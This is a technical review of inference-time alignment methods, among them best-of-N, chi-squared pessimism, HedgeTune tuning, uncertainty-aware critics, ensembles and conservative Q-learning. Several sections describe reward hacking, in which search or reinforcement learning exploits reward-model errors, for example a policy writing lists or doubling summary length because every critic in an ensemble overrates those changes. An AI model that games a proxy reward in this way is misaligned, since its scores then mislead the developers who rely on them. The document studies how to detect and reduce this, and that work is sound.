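Suppose the base model produces four answers with scores of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. For β = 0.5, the threshold is 0 and the weights are 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2, which average 1. Dividing each weight by four gives the selection probabilities. For β = 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.4 and the weights become 0, 0, 1 and 3.

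| Rule | Score 0 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 | Score 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| β = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best-of-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These weights give the highest expected score after subtracting β times the chi-squared divergence. That divergence is calculated by taking the ratio of new to base probability for each answer, subtracting 1, squaring the result, averaging over the base model's answers and halving. The squaring makes the penalty very large for favoring a rare answer. For a system that always returned an answer with a base probability of one in 4,000, the chi-squared divergence would be about 2,000, compared with a KL divergence of 8.3. At β = 0.05, the penalty would be 100 for chi-squared and 0.41 for KL, while the reward can rise by at most 1.

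The difference matters when one answer's score is far too high. Suppose that, of 4,000 answers, one bad answer scores 1.0 and the rest are split evenly among scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Best-of-4,000 returns the bad answer. At β = 0.05, the KL-penalised target picks it 69% of the time and the chi-squared version about 0.3%. The two penalties are on different scales, so a larger β would make the KL version pick it less often too, but Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that in some cases no β gives the KL version the same guarantee. The chi-squared version would return the answer just as rarely if its score were right, because the method can't distinguish a rare excellent answer from a rare mistake.

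With enough samples, roughly 1/β times a logarithmic factor, the regret is at most a constant times

ε × √C + β × C + ε² / β

At β = ε/√C, all three terms equal ε × √C, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. In the example with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, they add up to 0.09, half the best figure for best-of-N. With ε = 0.0001, they add up to 0.0009, compared with 0.0088 for best-of-N. The missing constants could shift both results, but the advantage grows as the reward model improves. Once β is fixed, more samples cannot make the guarantee worse. But a developer rarely knows C or ε for a given prompt, so β still needs tuning.

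### Small gains in the experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K, MATH and the mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters.

| Task and method | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 3B | Armo, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
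| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

The margins of error are about one point on GSM8K and four to six on the other tasks, so only the first comparison, with the smallest reward model on GSM8K, shows a clear difference. There, best-of-N scored below the base model, and pessimism prevented the drop. The comparison favors pessimism because the researchers used the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. A smaller N would have reduced the drop.

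Huang and colleagues suspect that the tasks explain the small gains. When answers are either right or wrong, the average and the largest ratio are both 1/p, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen N will do nearly as well. They expect a larger benefit from finer measures of quality, such as whether each step of a proof is correct, but they did not test this.

### Finding the point where true reward starts to fall

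A developer who keeps best-of-N needs a way to choose N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proposes an algorithm for this called HedgeTune. It needs a set of answers from the base model, each with a reward-model score and a true reward, which can come from people or from a stronger judge that is too expensive for everyday use. The developer runs the calibration once, before deployment.

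HedgeTune converts each reward-model score into its percentile u among the base model's answers. Since the winner's percentile has the density N × u^(N−1) derived earlier, HedgeTune can compute the expected true reward for every N from the same set of answers. It then solves for the N at which this expected reward stops rising. Large N requires a lot of data because the results depend on the highest percentiles. With N = 100, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores 63% of the time, but only ten of 1,000 answers fall in that range.

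Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction once. The theorem is too general. Suppose an answer is good if its score lies between the 50th and 70th percentiles or in the top 1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-2 returns a good answer 26% of the time, best-of-10 only 12% and best-of-100 63%. For best-of-N, the claim holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises. A developer should therefore calculate the whole curve of expected true reward against N, since a solver that looks for a single peak could stop at N = 2.

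The algorithm can also tune soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/β). For the four answers above and β = 0.2, these probabilities are 0.01, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. In an artificial test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the researchers reversed the relation between score and true reward for only the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with the right β earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

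A more realistic test used small reward models trained on preferences generated by a larger one, which served as the true reward. When true reward rose and then fell, tuning N or β kept it near its peak. When higher scores from the small model consistently went with lower true reward, the best choice was not to use those scores at all.

### The case for keeping best-of-N

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-N more favorably than the 2025 paper, which Block co-wrote. They observe that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better in practice than the chi-squared algorithm, and they attribute its theoretical disadvantage to how the 2025 paper measured success and error.

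They replace expected reward with the win rate, the probability that a judge prefers the system's answer to one from the base model. They measure the reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two base-model answers is better, instead of by squared error. This error measure suits best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every score would change the squared error but not which answer best-of-N picks. By these measures, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared algorithm can do arbitrarily worse than the alternative they propose.

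Too large an N still lowers the win rate. To address this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers and returning one at random from the top 1/M by score. With M = 2, the system would choose with equal probability between the answers that scored 0.6 and 1.0. However large N is, no answer can become more than about M times as probable as under the base model. In the example with 4,000 answers and one inflated score, a system using M = 10 would return the bad answer once in 400 attempts on average. The method needs no threshold calculation or rejection sampling, though M still needs tuning. Sriraman and Block present it without experiments in the main comparison and expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a developer can tune N.

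Which result matters more depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. The win rate measures how often answers win, but not by how much. A system whose answers are slightly better 99 times in 100 and dangerous once has a win rate of 99%, even if the one failure outweighs all the improvements. Expected reward includes the size of that failure, provided the reward scale reflects it. The case for best-of-N is strong when choosing between polite replies, but the 2025 analysis is more relevant where rare answers can do serious harm.

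### From complete answers to stepwise search

The guarantees for complete answers do not carry over to search that chooses at many steps. They depend on the system choosing only once, which limits how much it can favor an answer that the reward model overrates. The chi-squared weights can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.25 that factor is 5, but applying the same rule at each of ten steps could make a text almost ten million times more probable. Stepwise search also relies on scores for unfinished text, and Rohatgi and colleagues' constructions show that these scores can mislead the search even when their average error is tiny.

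Tuning also takes more work in stepwise search. HedgeTune can predict the effect of a larger N from one set of answers because every candidate comes from the base model. In stepwise search, changing K changes the prefixes, so the developer has to generate and judge new text for every setting.

Guided decoding can recover part of the guarantee if it writes several complete answers independently and InferenceTimePessimism or a tuned best-of-N then chooses one. The theory allows any policy that can be sampled to replace the base model, including the guided system. But ε must then be the reward model's error on guided answers, and C must compare the target with the guided system. The guarantee will be weaker the more search has discarded good answers or filled the set with overrated ones.

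## Estimating when the critic does not know

A support constraint keeps search away from all improbable text, including text the critic scores correctly. If each score came with an estimate of how wrong it might be, search could move further from the base model where the scores are reliable. Several methods produce such an estimate, but most measure how much a set of critics disagree, and critics can agree and still be wrong.

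### Two meanings of a score of 0.5

A critic may score a prefix at 0.5 because half of its completions succeed, and more training data would not change that score. Model uncertainty is a different case, in which the critic gives 0.5 because the training data contain nothing similar, and the true value could be 0.1 or 0.9.

To separate the two, suppose that several critics fit the training data equally well, and let p be the score that each gives the same prefix. For an outcome of 0 or 1,

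total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across critics

The first term measures the randomness of the outcome, and the second measures model uncertainty. If every critic gives 0.5, the terms are 0.25 and 0. If half give 0.1 and half give 0.9, the terms are 0.09 and 0.16. The total is 0.25 in both cases because it depends only on the average score, so no formula that uses only that score can distinguish them.

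*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) trains a critic, BetaPRM, to output a concentration κ in addition to its score. For each training prefix, the critic learns a distribution over the chance of success that makes the observed number of successes in 16 completions likely. A higher κ means a narrower distribution. With a score of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.29 for κ = 2 and 0.07 for κ = 50.

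The BetaPRM experiments used the critic's uncertainty estimate, κ, to decide when to stop sampling answers. On MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, BetaPRM reached 26.0% accuracy, compared with 22.4% for an ordinary critic whose uncertainty came from the score alone, and it used 21% fewer tokens. The two critics were also trained differently, so the uncertainty estimate may not explain the whole gain. Because the network learns κ from the same data as the score, κ can be as wrong as the score on an unfamiliar prefix.

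*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty by how much the base model's proposed next steps differ. Its search method explores less where the proposals are nearly identical, which cut token use by up to 90% at similar accuracy. But the method assigns low uncertainty to near-identical proposals even if the critic's training data contained nothing like them.

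### Calibrating the scores

Calibration corrects scores that are too high or too low on average. Park and colleagues collected prefixes from 500 training problems, estimated each prefix's success rate from repeated completions, and retrained the critic's last layer to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of that rate. If the predicted 10% quantile is 0.2, about one in ten similar prefixes should have a true success rate below 0.2.

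The expected calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.09 on MATH500 with the smallest Llama model, and from 0.51 to 0.07 on AIME with a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The AIME result is less impressive than it looks because the Qwen model solves only 14% of those problems, so lowering every score would remove most of the error. Park and colleagues note that a critic that always predicted the average success rate would have no calibration error.

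Calibrated scores help decide how many answers to sample. Getting at least one correct answer with 99% probability takes seven attempts if each succeeds half the time, but 90 if each succeeds 5% of the time. When this calculation used the original scores, the system sampled only about one answer per problem, and the small Llama model's accuracy on MATH500 was 22.8%, compared with 47.6% for best-of-64. With the calibrated 10% quantile, the model reached 46.2% accuracy with 64% as many samples as best-of-64.

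Park and colleagues fit each quantile separately, so the predicted 90% quantile can be lower than the 50% one. Ma and colleagues prevent this by learning a single function that always rises with the quantile level, which also gives any other quantile without retraining.

Both teams calibrated on ordinary samples. A quantile that is right for nine in ten of those prefixes may be wrong much more often among prefixes that search selects for their high scores. Adding searched prefixes to the calibration data would help, but only for searches similar to the one that produced them.

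### Four estimators and their cost

The most direct way to estimate model uncertainty is to train several critics with different random seeds. The average of their value estimates is the score, and the standard deviation is the estimate of uncertainty. Five critics take five times as much memory and computation as one.

An ensemble takes less compute if its members share everything except the last layer. The large network turns the prefix into a list of numbers, called features, and several small "heads" each calculate a score from them. The scores cannot disagree about a difference that the features do not capture. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, keeps the heads from becoming too similar by penalising each one for moving far from its own random starting point. A compromise is to give each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights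 added throughout the network. This saves memory but still needs a full pass per member. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than linear heads did.

Dropout needs only one critic, which scores the prefix several times with random parts of its network switched off, as in the monitoring check described earlier. The standard deviation of the scores serves as the uncertainty estimate. The usual justification assumes that the developers also used dropout in training, so with a ready-made critic it is worth checking whether they did.

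The last estimator does not use the critic's scores. Developers train a small network to predict a larger model's features on familiar text, then measure its prediction error on a new prefix. A large error suggests that the text is unfamiliar. The "caution" experiments discussed later use this method. The method can detect unfamiliar text even when the members of an ensemble would agree on the score, but it also flags unusual text that the critic scores correctly. If the small network generalises too well, its error can stay low on unfamiliar text, and the method then misses that text.

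Song and colleagues measured 32 milliseconds for one pass of a critic with dropout and 571 milliseconds for generating a reasoning step of average length. At those speeds, the estimators would take roughly the following times, though a system can run several passes in parallel.

| Estimator | Work per prefix | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate critics | Five full passes | 160 ms |
| Several heads on one network | One full pass and the heads | Just over 32 ms |
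| Dropout, seven repeats | Seven full passes | 224 ms |
| Feature-prediction error | One full pass and a small network | Just over 32 ms |

*RewardUQ* compares head ensembles, LoRA ensembles, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. The Bayesian last layer treats a prefix as uncertain when its features point in a direction that was rare in training. The comparison counts confident mistakes, where the model prefers the worse of two answers and the ranges of their plausible scores do not overlap. No method was best in every test. Methods that leave the large network unchanged did much better when that network had already been trained to score answers, so the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of estimator. All the tests used finished answers, so they do not show which method works best on prefixes.

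### Tree search with dropout

Song and colleagues built a complete search system around dropout. Their evidence that critics are unreliable on unfamiliar reasoning comes from 50 MATH500 problems, on which they ran beam search ten times for each pairing of two critics with two base models. When the base model's text differed from the critic's training data, accuracy was lower and the scores varied more between passes. But accuracy also depends on the base model's strength, and a comparison of four pairs cannot show whether the critic misjudged the prefixes on which its scores varied most.

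Their search repeats three stages at every step:

1. Score each candidate seven times with dropout and calculate the mean and variance. Treat candidates with a variance above 0.003 as unfamiliar.
2. Choose the unfamiliar candidates whose mean plus a bonus is at most 0.04 below the best familiar candidate's mean. Give them extra passes, with more for those that score higher.
3. Divide the next continuations among the candidates in proportion to exp(mean / 0.2).

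The paper applies the threshold of 0.003 to the standard deviation, but that value makes sense only for the variance. The correct step in the paper's own example has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so it would count as unfamiliar if the threshold applied to the standard deviation.

The bonus is 0.3 × √(2 ln t / K), where t is the step number and K is the number of passes. At the fifth step with seven passes, it is 0.20. The bonus keeps some candidates that the critic may have underrated, but high variance never reduces a candidate's share of the continuations in stage 3. Extra passes average out the noise from dropout, but they don't correct the score if the critic overrates a step on average.

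The theoretical argument compares this kind of search with one that trusts a single score. Suppose each of T steps includes an unfamiliar candidate with probability ε. When one is present, the critic picks a wrong candidate with probability at least ρ, and each wrong pick lowers the final chance of success by at least Δ. Trusting a single score then lowers the chance of success by at least T × ε × ρ × Δ on average. If ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, that is at least 0.1 over ten steps and 0.2 over twenty.

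The uncertainty-aware search averages the scores of K plausible critics and adds a bonus. Apart from a constant, its loss is at most 2ε times the sum of √(2 ln t / K) over steps t = 1 to T. If K grows in proportion to t, this bound grows roughly like √(T ln T), slower than T.

The proof assumes that the average over plausible critics equals the true value, which rules out the systematic overestimates that Park and colleagues measured. It also requires the number of passes to increase with each step, whereas the experiments begin every step with seven. The limit on the loss is uninformative for short searches. With K = t, ten steps and ε = 0.2, it allows a loss of 2.8, but a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

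A second version replaces the fixed settings with a small network called the controller. At each step, the controller sets the two budgets, two thresholds and two temperatures based on the scores, their uncertainty, the depth and the remaining budget. It first learned to imitate the fixed rule, then trained by reinforcement learning for 500 rounds. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus up to 0.05 for computation.

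The table gives average accuracy over 15 combinations of base model and critic, with budgets from 4 to 256 candidates. Song and colleagues included the extra scoring in their method's budget, counting 18 passes as one generated step. DORA, the strongest competing method, spreads its budget over different lines of reasoning.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.1% | 10.6% |
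| Beam search | 64.6% | 10.6% |
| DORA | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| Dropout, fixed rule | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| Dropout, learned controller | 72.4% | 17.4% |

The paper's text gives 73.7% for the controller on MATH-500, but the results in its table average 72.4%. The controller leads DORA by about one problem on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

Removing the uncertainty estimate from the fixed rule lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 2.1 points for a Qwen model with a Qwen critic. With the older Math-Shepherd critic, accuracy fell by 4.3 points for the same model and 6.8 for a Llama model. These larger drops fit the idea that uncertainty matters most when the critic is poorly matched to the text. However, the version without uncertainty scored each candidate only once, so it also lost the averaging over several passes. Song and colleagues did not test a version that averaged the same number of passes but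 ignored the variance.

### When all the critics make the same mistake

Ensembles and dropout can reveal an error only if their scores disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how often reward models for finished answers disagree. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, changing only the random seeds. On held-out data, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time.

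Averaging five reward models led to better choices among summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen summaries beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that did not. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so these figures may be too high.

Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that the whole ensemble shared. A dialogue model trained against the ensemble wrote about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length. The ensemble's members all scored these changes as improvements, so comparing their scores gave no warning. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that dropout has the same weakness, because a network can extrapolate in the same wrong direction whichever part is switched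 off.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) supports this finding. An ensemble of language models judged the answers of a model in training, and the ensemble's reward kept rising after the model's true accuracy on GSM8K had begun to fall.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement misses such errors. Suppose each of J critics makes an error c that all of them share, plus an independent error of its own with variance v. Then

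variance of the average's error = Var(c) + v / J

expected disagreement = v × (J − 1) / J

The shared error c does not appear in the second line. Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone cannot reveal it. If an answer is 0.3 worse than assumed and every critic overrates it by 0.3 more, the scores stay the same.

In one test by Afrin and Shihab, the errors of four reward models were so strongly correlated that averaging them helped only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models. If every pair has the same correlation, it must be about 0.56, and even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. These figures may be too pessimistic, because the test measured errors against another learned judge, whose own random errors look like errors the four models share. In a separate test with known answers, averaging five models chose a correct answer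 2.8 percentage points more often than using one. Penalising disagreement between the models did no better than plain averaging, but the base model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test could have missed a small benefit.

Critics trained on the same data are likely to share confident mistakes. Suppose that 90% of the base model's solutions containing the line "checking the result confirms this" are correct. Critics trained on these solutions will learn to score that line highly, whatever their random seeds. If search then finds wrong solutions that contain the line but no actual check, every critic may give them 0.9. Their scores will vary little under dropout, and feature-prediction error may stay low because the text looks ordinary. The critics are less likely to all share a mistake if they differ in pretraining, training problems or label sources, but only testing the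 answers independently of the critics can show whether a confident score is right.

### Testing the uncertainty estimate

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if the critic's measured error rises with it on the prefixes that search visits. This is far from guaranteed. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which uncertainty was only weakly related to a reward model's error. A developer can test the relation with prefixes from the audit described earlier:

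1. Take a random sample of all the candidates that the search scored, including those it discarded.
2. Complete each prefix in two separate batches, with success rates p₁ and p₂, and calculate (score − p₁) × (score − p₂). Averaged over many prefixes, this product equals the critic's mean squared error, without the extra error that chance adds to a single batch.
3. Group prefixes of similar depth, length and score. Within each group, compare the average error of the most uncertain quarter with that of the least uncertain quarter.

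Grouping by depth matters because uncertainty and error may both rise with depth. They would then be correlated across the whole sample even if the uncertainty estimate could not identify bad scores among candidates at the same depth, which are usually the ones search has to choose between. Grouping by score checks whether the estimate adds information beyond the score. The developer should also rank the prefixes by their probability under the base model. If that ranking predicts the error equally well, the extra passes waste computation.

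Averages can hide confident mistakes, so the developer should also take the least uncertain quarter of prefixes and count how many the critic overrates by more than, say, 0.3. Even if it overrates none of 250 such prefixes by that much, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). At that rate, if a search scored 640 candidates and a quarter of them had uncertainty this low, the critic would overrate about two of those 160 by that much on average.

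If the search starts using the uncertainty estimate to choose which prefixes to keep, the developer has to repeat the test. A search that avoids uncertain prefixes will favour those whose uncertainty is underestimated, just as it already favours those whose value is overestimated.

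## Lowering the scores of uncertain continuations

Once every score comes with an uncertainty estimate, a search can subtract some of that uncertainty before it compares continuations:

lowered score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

The search keeps the continuation with the highest lowered score. The developer chooses λ, and with λ = 0 the rule is ordinary search. Suppose the base model proposes three continuations:

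| Continuation | Estimate | Uncertainty | Lowered score, λ = 1 | Lowered score, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Ordinary search picks B, the rule with λ = 1 picks A, and the rule with λ = 4 picks C. Any λ between 0.6 and about 3.3 gives A.

Taking A instead of B gives up 0.15 of estimated value. This is often worthwhile, because the highest of several estimates tends to be too high, and by more when its uncertainty is larger. Taking C instead of A is harder to justify, because too much caution also loses value. If the uncertainties are standard deviations of independent, normally distributed errors, C is better than A only about 3% of the time.

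### Why the loss depends on the best path

The main theoretical argument for this rule comes from offline reinforcement learning. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, start with a choice among actions that the data cover unevenly. Suppose a good action has a true value of 0.5 and appears 100 times in the data, while a bad one has a true value of 0 and appears once. If each observed reward has a standard deviation of 1, the bad action has the higher average 31% of the time. With twenty such bad actions, at least one almost always has a higher average than the good one. Subtracting two standard errors from each average lowers the probability to about 1% with one bad action and about 20% with twenty.

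Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, extends the rule to many steps, working backwards from the last. At each step it estimates an action's reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty Γ, clips the result to the range of possible values, and chooses the action with the highest resulting value. It uses that value in the estimates for the preceding step, so penalties at later steps also lower the estimates at earlier ones.

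The guarantee requires Γ to be at least as large as the error of every estimate. For a single choice, the proof takes one line:

true(chosen) ≥ estimate(chosen) − Γ(chosen) ≥ estimate(best) − Γ(best) ≥ true(best) − 2Γ(best)

The first and last steps hold because Γ bounds the errors, and the middle one holds because the chosen action has the highest lowered score. The loss is therefore at most twice the uncertainty of the best action, however uncertain the others are. For a sequence of decisions, Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path.

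If the uncertainties in the table are firm bounds, A is worth between 0.65 and 0.75 and B between 0.55 and 1. The rule with λ = 1 picks A, which is correct when A is the best continuation, and adding a hundred more continuations as uncertain as B would not change the guarantee for A. If B is worth 1, picking A loses up to 0.35.

This limits the theorem's guarantee for a search that leaves the critic's training data. On a hard problem, the best path may run through unfamiliar text, where the penalties are large. The loss the theorem allows can then exceed the whole range of the reward. Jin and colleagues show that this part of the loss is unavoidable. For a class of problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, their algorithm's guarantee matches the best possible one up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

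A wider search also needs a larger λ, because the penalty has to cover all the estimates at once. If the errors are independent and normal, a bound that holds 95% of the time needs λ = 2.0 for one candidate, λ = 3.4 for 64 candidates at once, and λ = 3.9 for 640. In the example above, that is already enough to make the rule pick C. A developer who wants good average results will usually prefer a smaller λ than the theorem requires.

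The theorem also gives no method for constructing a suitable Γ. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) describes a version that divides a constant by the square root of the number of times an action appears in the data. This doesn't work for text, because nearly every long prefix has a count of zero and so gets the same penalty. Jin and colleagues' linear version instead measures uncertainty from the direction of the features, like the Bayesian last layer described earlier. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty of the same form for language models by taking the lowest score that any plausible reward model would give. If scores are linear in an answer's features, the set of plausible models is an ellipsoid, and its size determines λ.

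### Conservative Q-learning

A developer can also build the caution into the critic. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a second term to the usual squared error on the recorded data. This term is the average score of the actions the learned policy prefers minus the average score of the recorded actions, with the difference multiplied by a weight α. Minimising it lowers the scores of actions that are more likely under the policy than in the data, and raises the scores of the rest.

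For a critic that can store a separate value for each action, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the size of the push:

score = ordinary estimate − α × (policy probability / data probability − 1)

Suppose one token appears 10% of the time in the data and another 90% of the time, and the new policy chooses each half the time. With α = 0.05, training lowers the first token's score by 0.20 and raises the second's by 0.02. The average score under the new policy falls by 0.09. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this average reduction is proportional to the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the data policy, the same kind of divergence that InferenceTimePessimism penalises.

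The method raises some scores, so not every score is a lower bound. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the policy's average value in each state is still a lower bound on its true value. They prefer this to lowering every score, which underestimates more than necessary. On many tasks, their policies earned two to five times the return of earlier methods.

The size of the penalty depends only on the two probabilities, so an unusual token that the critic scores correctly is lowered as much as an overrated token with the same probabilities. Kumar and colleagues apply the penalty only to new actions in recorded states, because ordinary training never uses the value of an unrecorded state, but they note that the policy may still reach such states in use. In text, a single unrecorded token creates an unrecorded prefix. The training penalty discourages choosing that token, but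 the scores after it are again extrapolations. The token penalty that Snell and colleagues preferred has the same limitation.

### Penalising some unfamiliar actions and sparing others

Later work mostly tries to make this caution more selective. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that conservative Q-learning did worse on two simulated walking and running tasks as the share of random actions in the data grew. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly argues that methods that stay within the recorded actions fail when the data contain few good ones, so it adapts the degree of caution from point to point.

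*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents DOSER, a method that sorts unfamiliar actions by where they lead. DOSER adds noise to an action, then uses a model trained on the recorded actions to remove the noise. If the result differs much from the original action, the action counts as unfamiliar. A second model predicts the next state. DOSER pulls an unfamiliar action's score towards the lowest possible value if the predicted state is also unfamiliar, or if it is worth less than the state that the best familiar action would reach. Other unfamiliar actions get a bonus.

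DOSER averaged 93.2 points over nine simulated movement tasks, compared with 77.6 for conservative Q-learning. A version that penalised all unfamiliar actions alike still averaged 91.6, so penalising them selectively added only 1.6 points. The rest of the lead may come from better detection of unfamiliar actions. Sorting actions by the next state is as hard to apply to text as Chen and colleagues' similar method.

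*Conservative Value Priors* (Valdettaro, Li and Faisal, 2026) replaces the worst case with a low starting assumption. The critic starts from a prior that every action is poor and raises its estimate as far as the data justify. Suppose the prior for each of the three continuations above has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the errors are normal. Combining this prior with the estimates gives 0.69 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.60 for C. The well-supported estimates hardly change, while B falls towards 0.2. However large the uncertainty becomes, it cannot push an estimate below 0.2.

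With a low enough and vague enough prior, every action whose value the data determine provably ranks above every action whose value the data leave open. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that each action's outcome is deterministic. Appending a token is deterministic, but recorded answers determine the exact value of few new prefixes, so a language-model critic would still depend on generalising from similar text.

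### Best-of-N with a caution penalty

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) provides the most direct test of the subtraction rule on language models, applying it to best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, curiosity rewards an agent for reaching states that a small network predicts badly. Caution instead uses the feature-prediction error described earlier as a penalty.

The features come from an intermediate layer of the reward model. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce them on the base model's answers to a set of training problems, so the method needs no labels beyond those that trained the reward model. For each new answer, the system rescales the score and the squared prediction error to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and subtracts the error from the score. It returns the answer with the highest result.

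Yu and colleagues generated up to 512 answers per problem with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with the small OASST reward model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K's training problems, then tested it on GSM8K, on MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best N | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
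|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty reduced the drop in accuracy between the best N and 512 answers from about eight points to 1.5. It also raised accuracy at the best N by 3.3 points, a gain that choosing N well could not have produced alone. The paper's text describes accuracy as rising steadily with N, but the table still shows a small fall.

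The penalty worked better when the predictor imitated the reward model's features than when it imitated a network with random weights, as in random network distillation, an earlier form of curiosity. With 512 answers, the reward model's features reached 81.0%, compared with 74.9% for the best setting with random features and 71.2% without a penalty in the same series of tests. Random features differ between texts in ways that may have nothing to do with the task.

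Larger predictors fitted the features with about half the error of the small ones but did slightly worse, ending at 78.4% and 80.2%, while the small ones ended between 81.3% and 82.2%. The larger networks probably predicted the features of unusual answers well too, which made the penalty less informative. Developers should therefore choose a predictor by how well it separates good answers from bad on checked examples, rather than by its training error.

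Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting with a linear reward, by a margin that grows at least as fast as the square root of log N. They acknowledge that the assumptions are strong.

### What the penalty detects

On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty did better without the reward model, by under two points on MATH-500 and by 11 points on BIG-Bench Hard with 512 answers. The penalty alone selects whichever of the 512 answers looks most like a typical answer to a GSM8K problem, without measuring its quality. Even on GSM8K, adding the reward model to the penalty improved the result by only about one point.

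Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model's scores are misleading on problems much harder than its training problems, while the penalty favors familiar patterns. Their examples suggest a more specific reason, which is that the penalty may favor answers in the requested format. The prompt includes an instruction to write the final number after a marker of four hash signs. Out of 1,000 answers to one problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first, but the combined score put it 996th. For another problem, a short, correct answer with the marker rose from 976th under the reward model to first under the combined score.

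An answer without the marker is unusual among the training answers, so the predictor may detect it easily. This would also explain the 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard. Many of its tasks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, on which random guesses would score far higher, so most of the answers that the reward model picked probably did not state a choice that the grader could recognise. If so, part of the gain comes from following format instructions, and a rule that discards answers without the marker might achieve that part with less computation.

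The improvement may also come from the base model's own consensus. If the base model usually reasons correctly, its typical answers are better than its unusual ones, and picking a typical answer works for the same reason as majority voting. Comparing caution with majority voting, after removing badly formatted answers from both, would show how much the penalty contributes beyond these two effects. Without that comparison, the results are good evidence that caution prevents large losses from a poor reward model, but weaker evidence that it detects where the reward model is wrong.

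Yu and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only). Final accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 0.8, where the penalty counts four times as much as the reward model's score. A weight this high could discard useful information from a better reward model.

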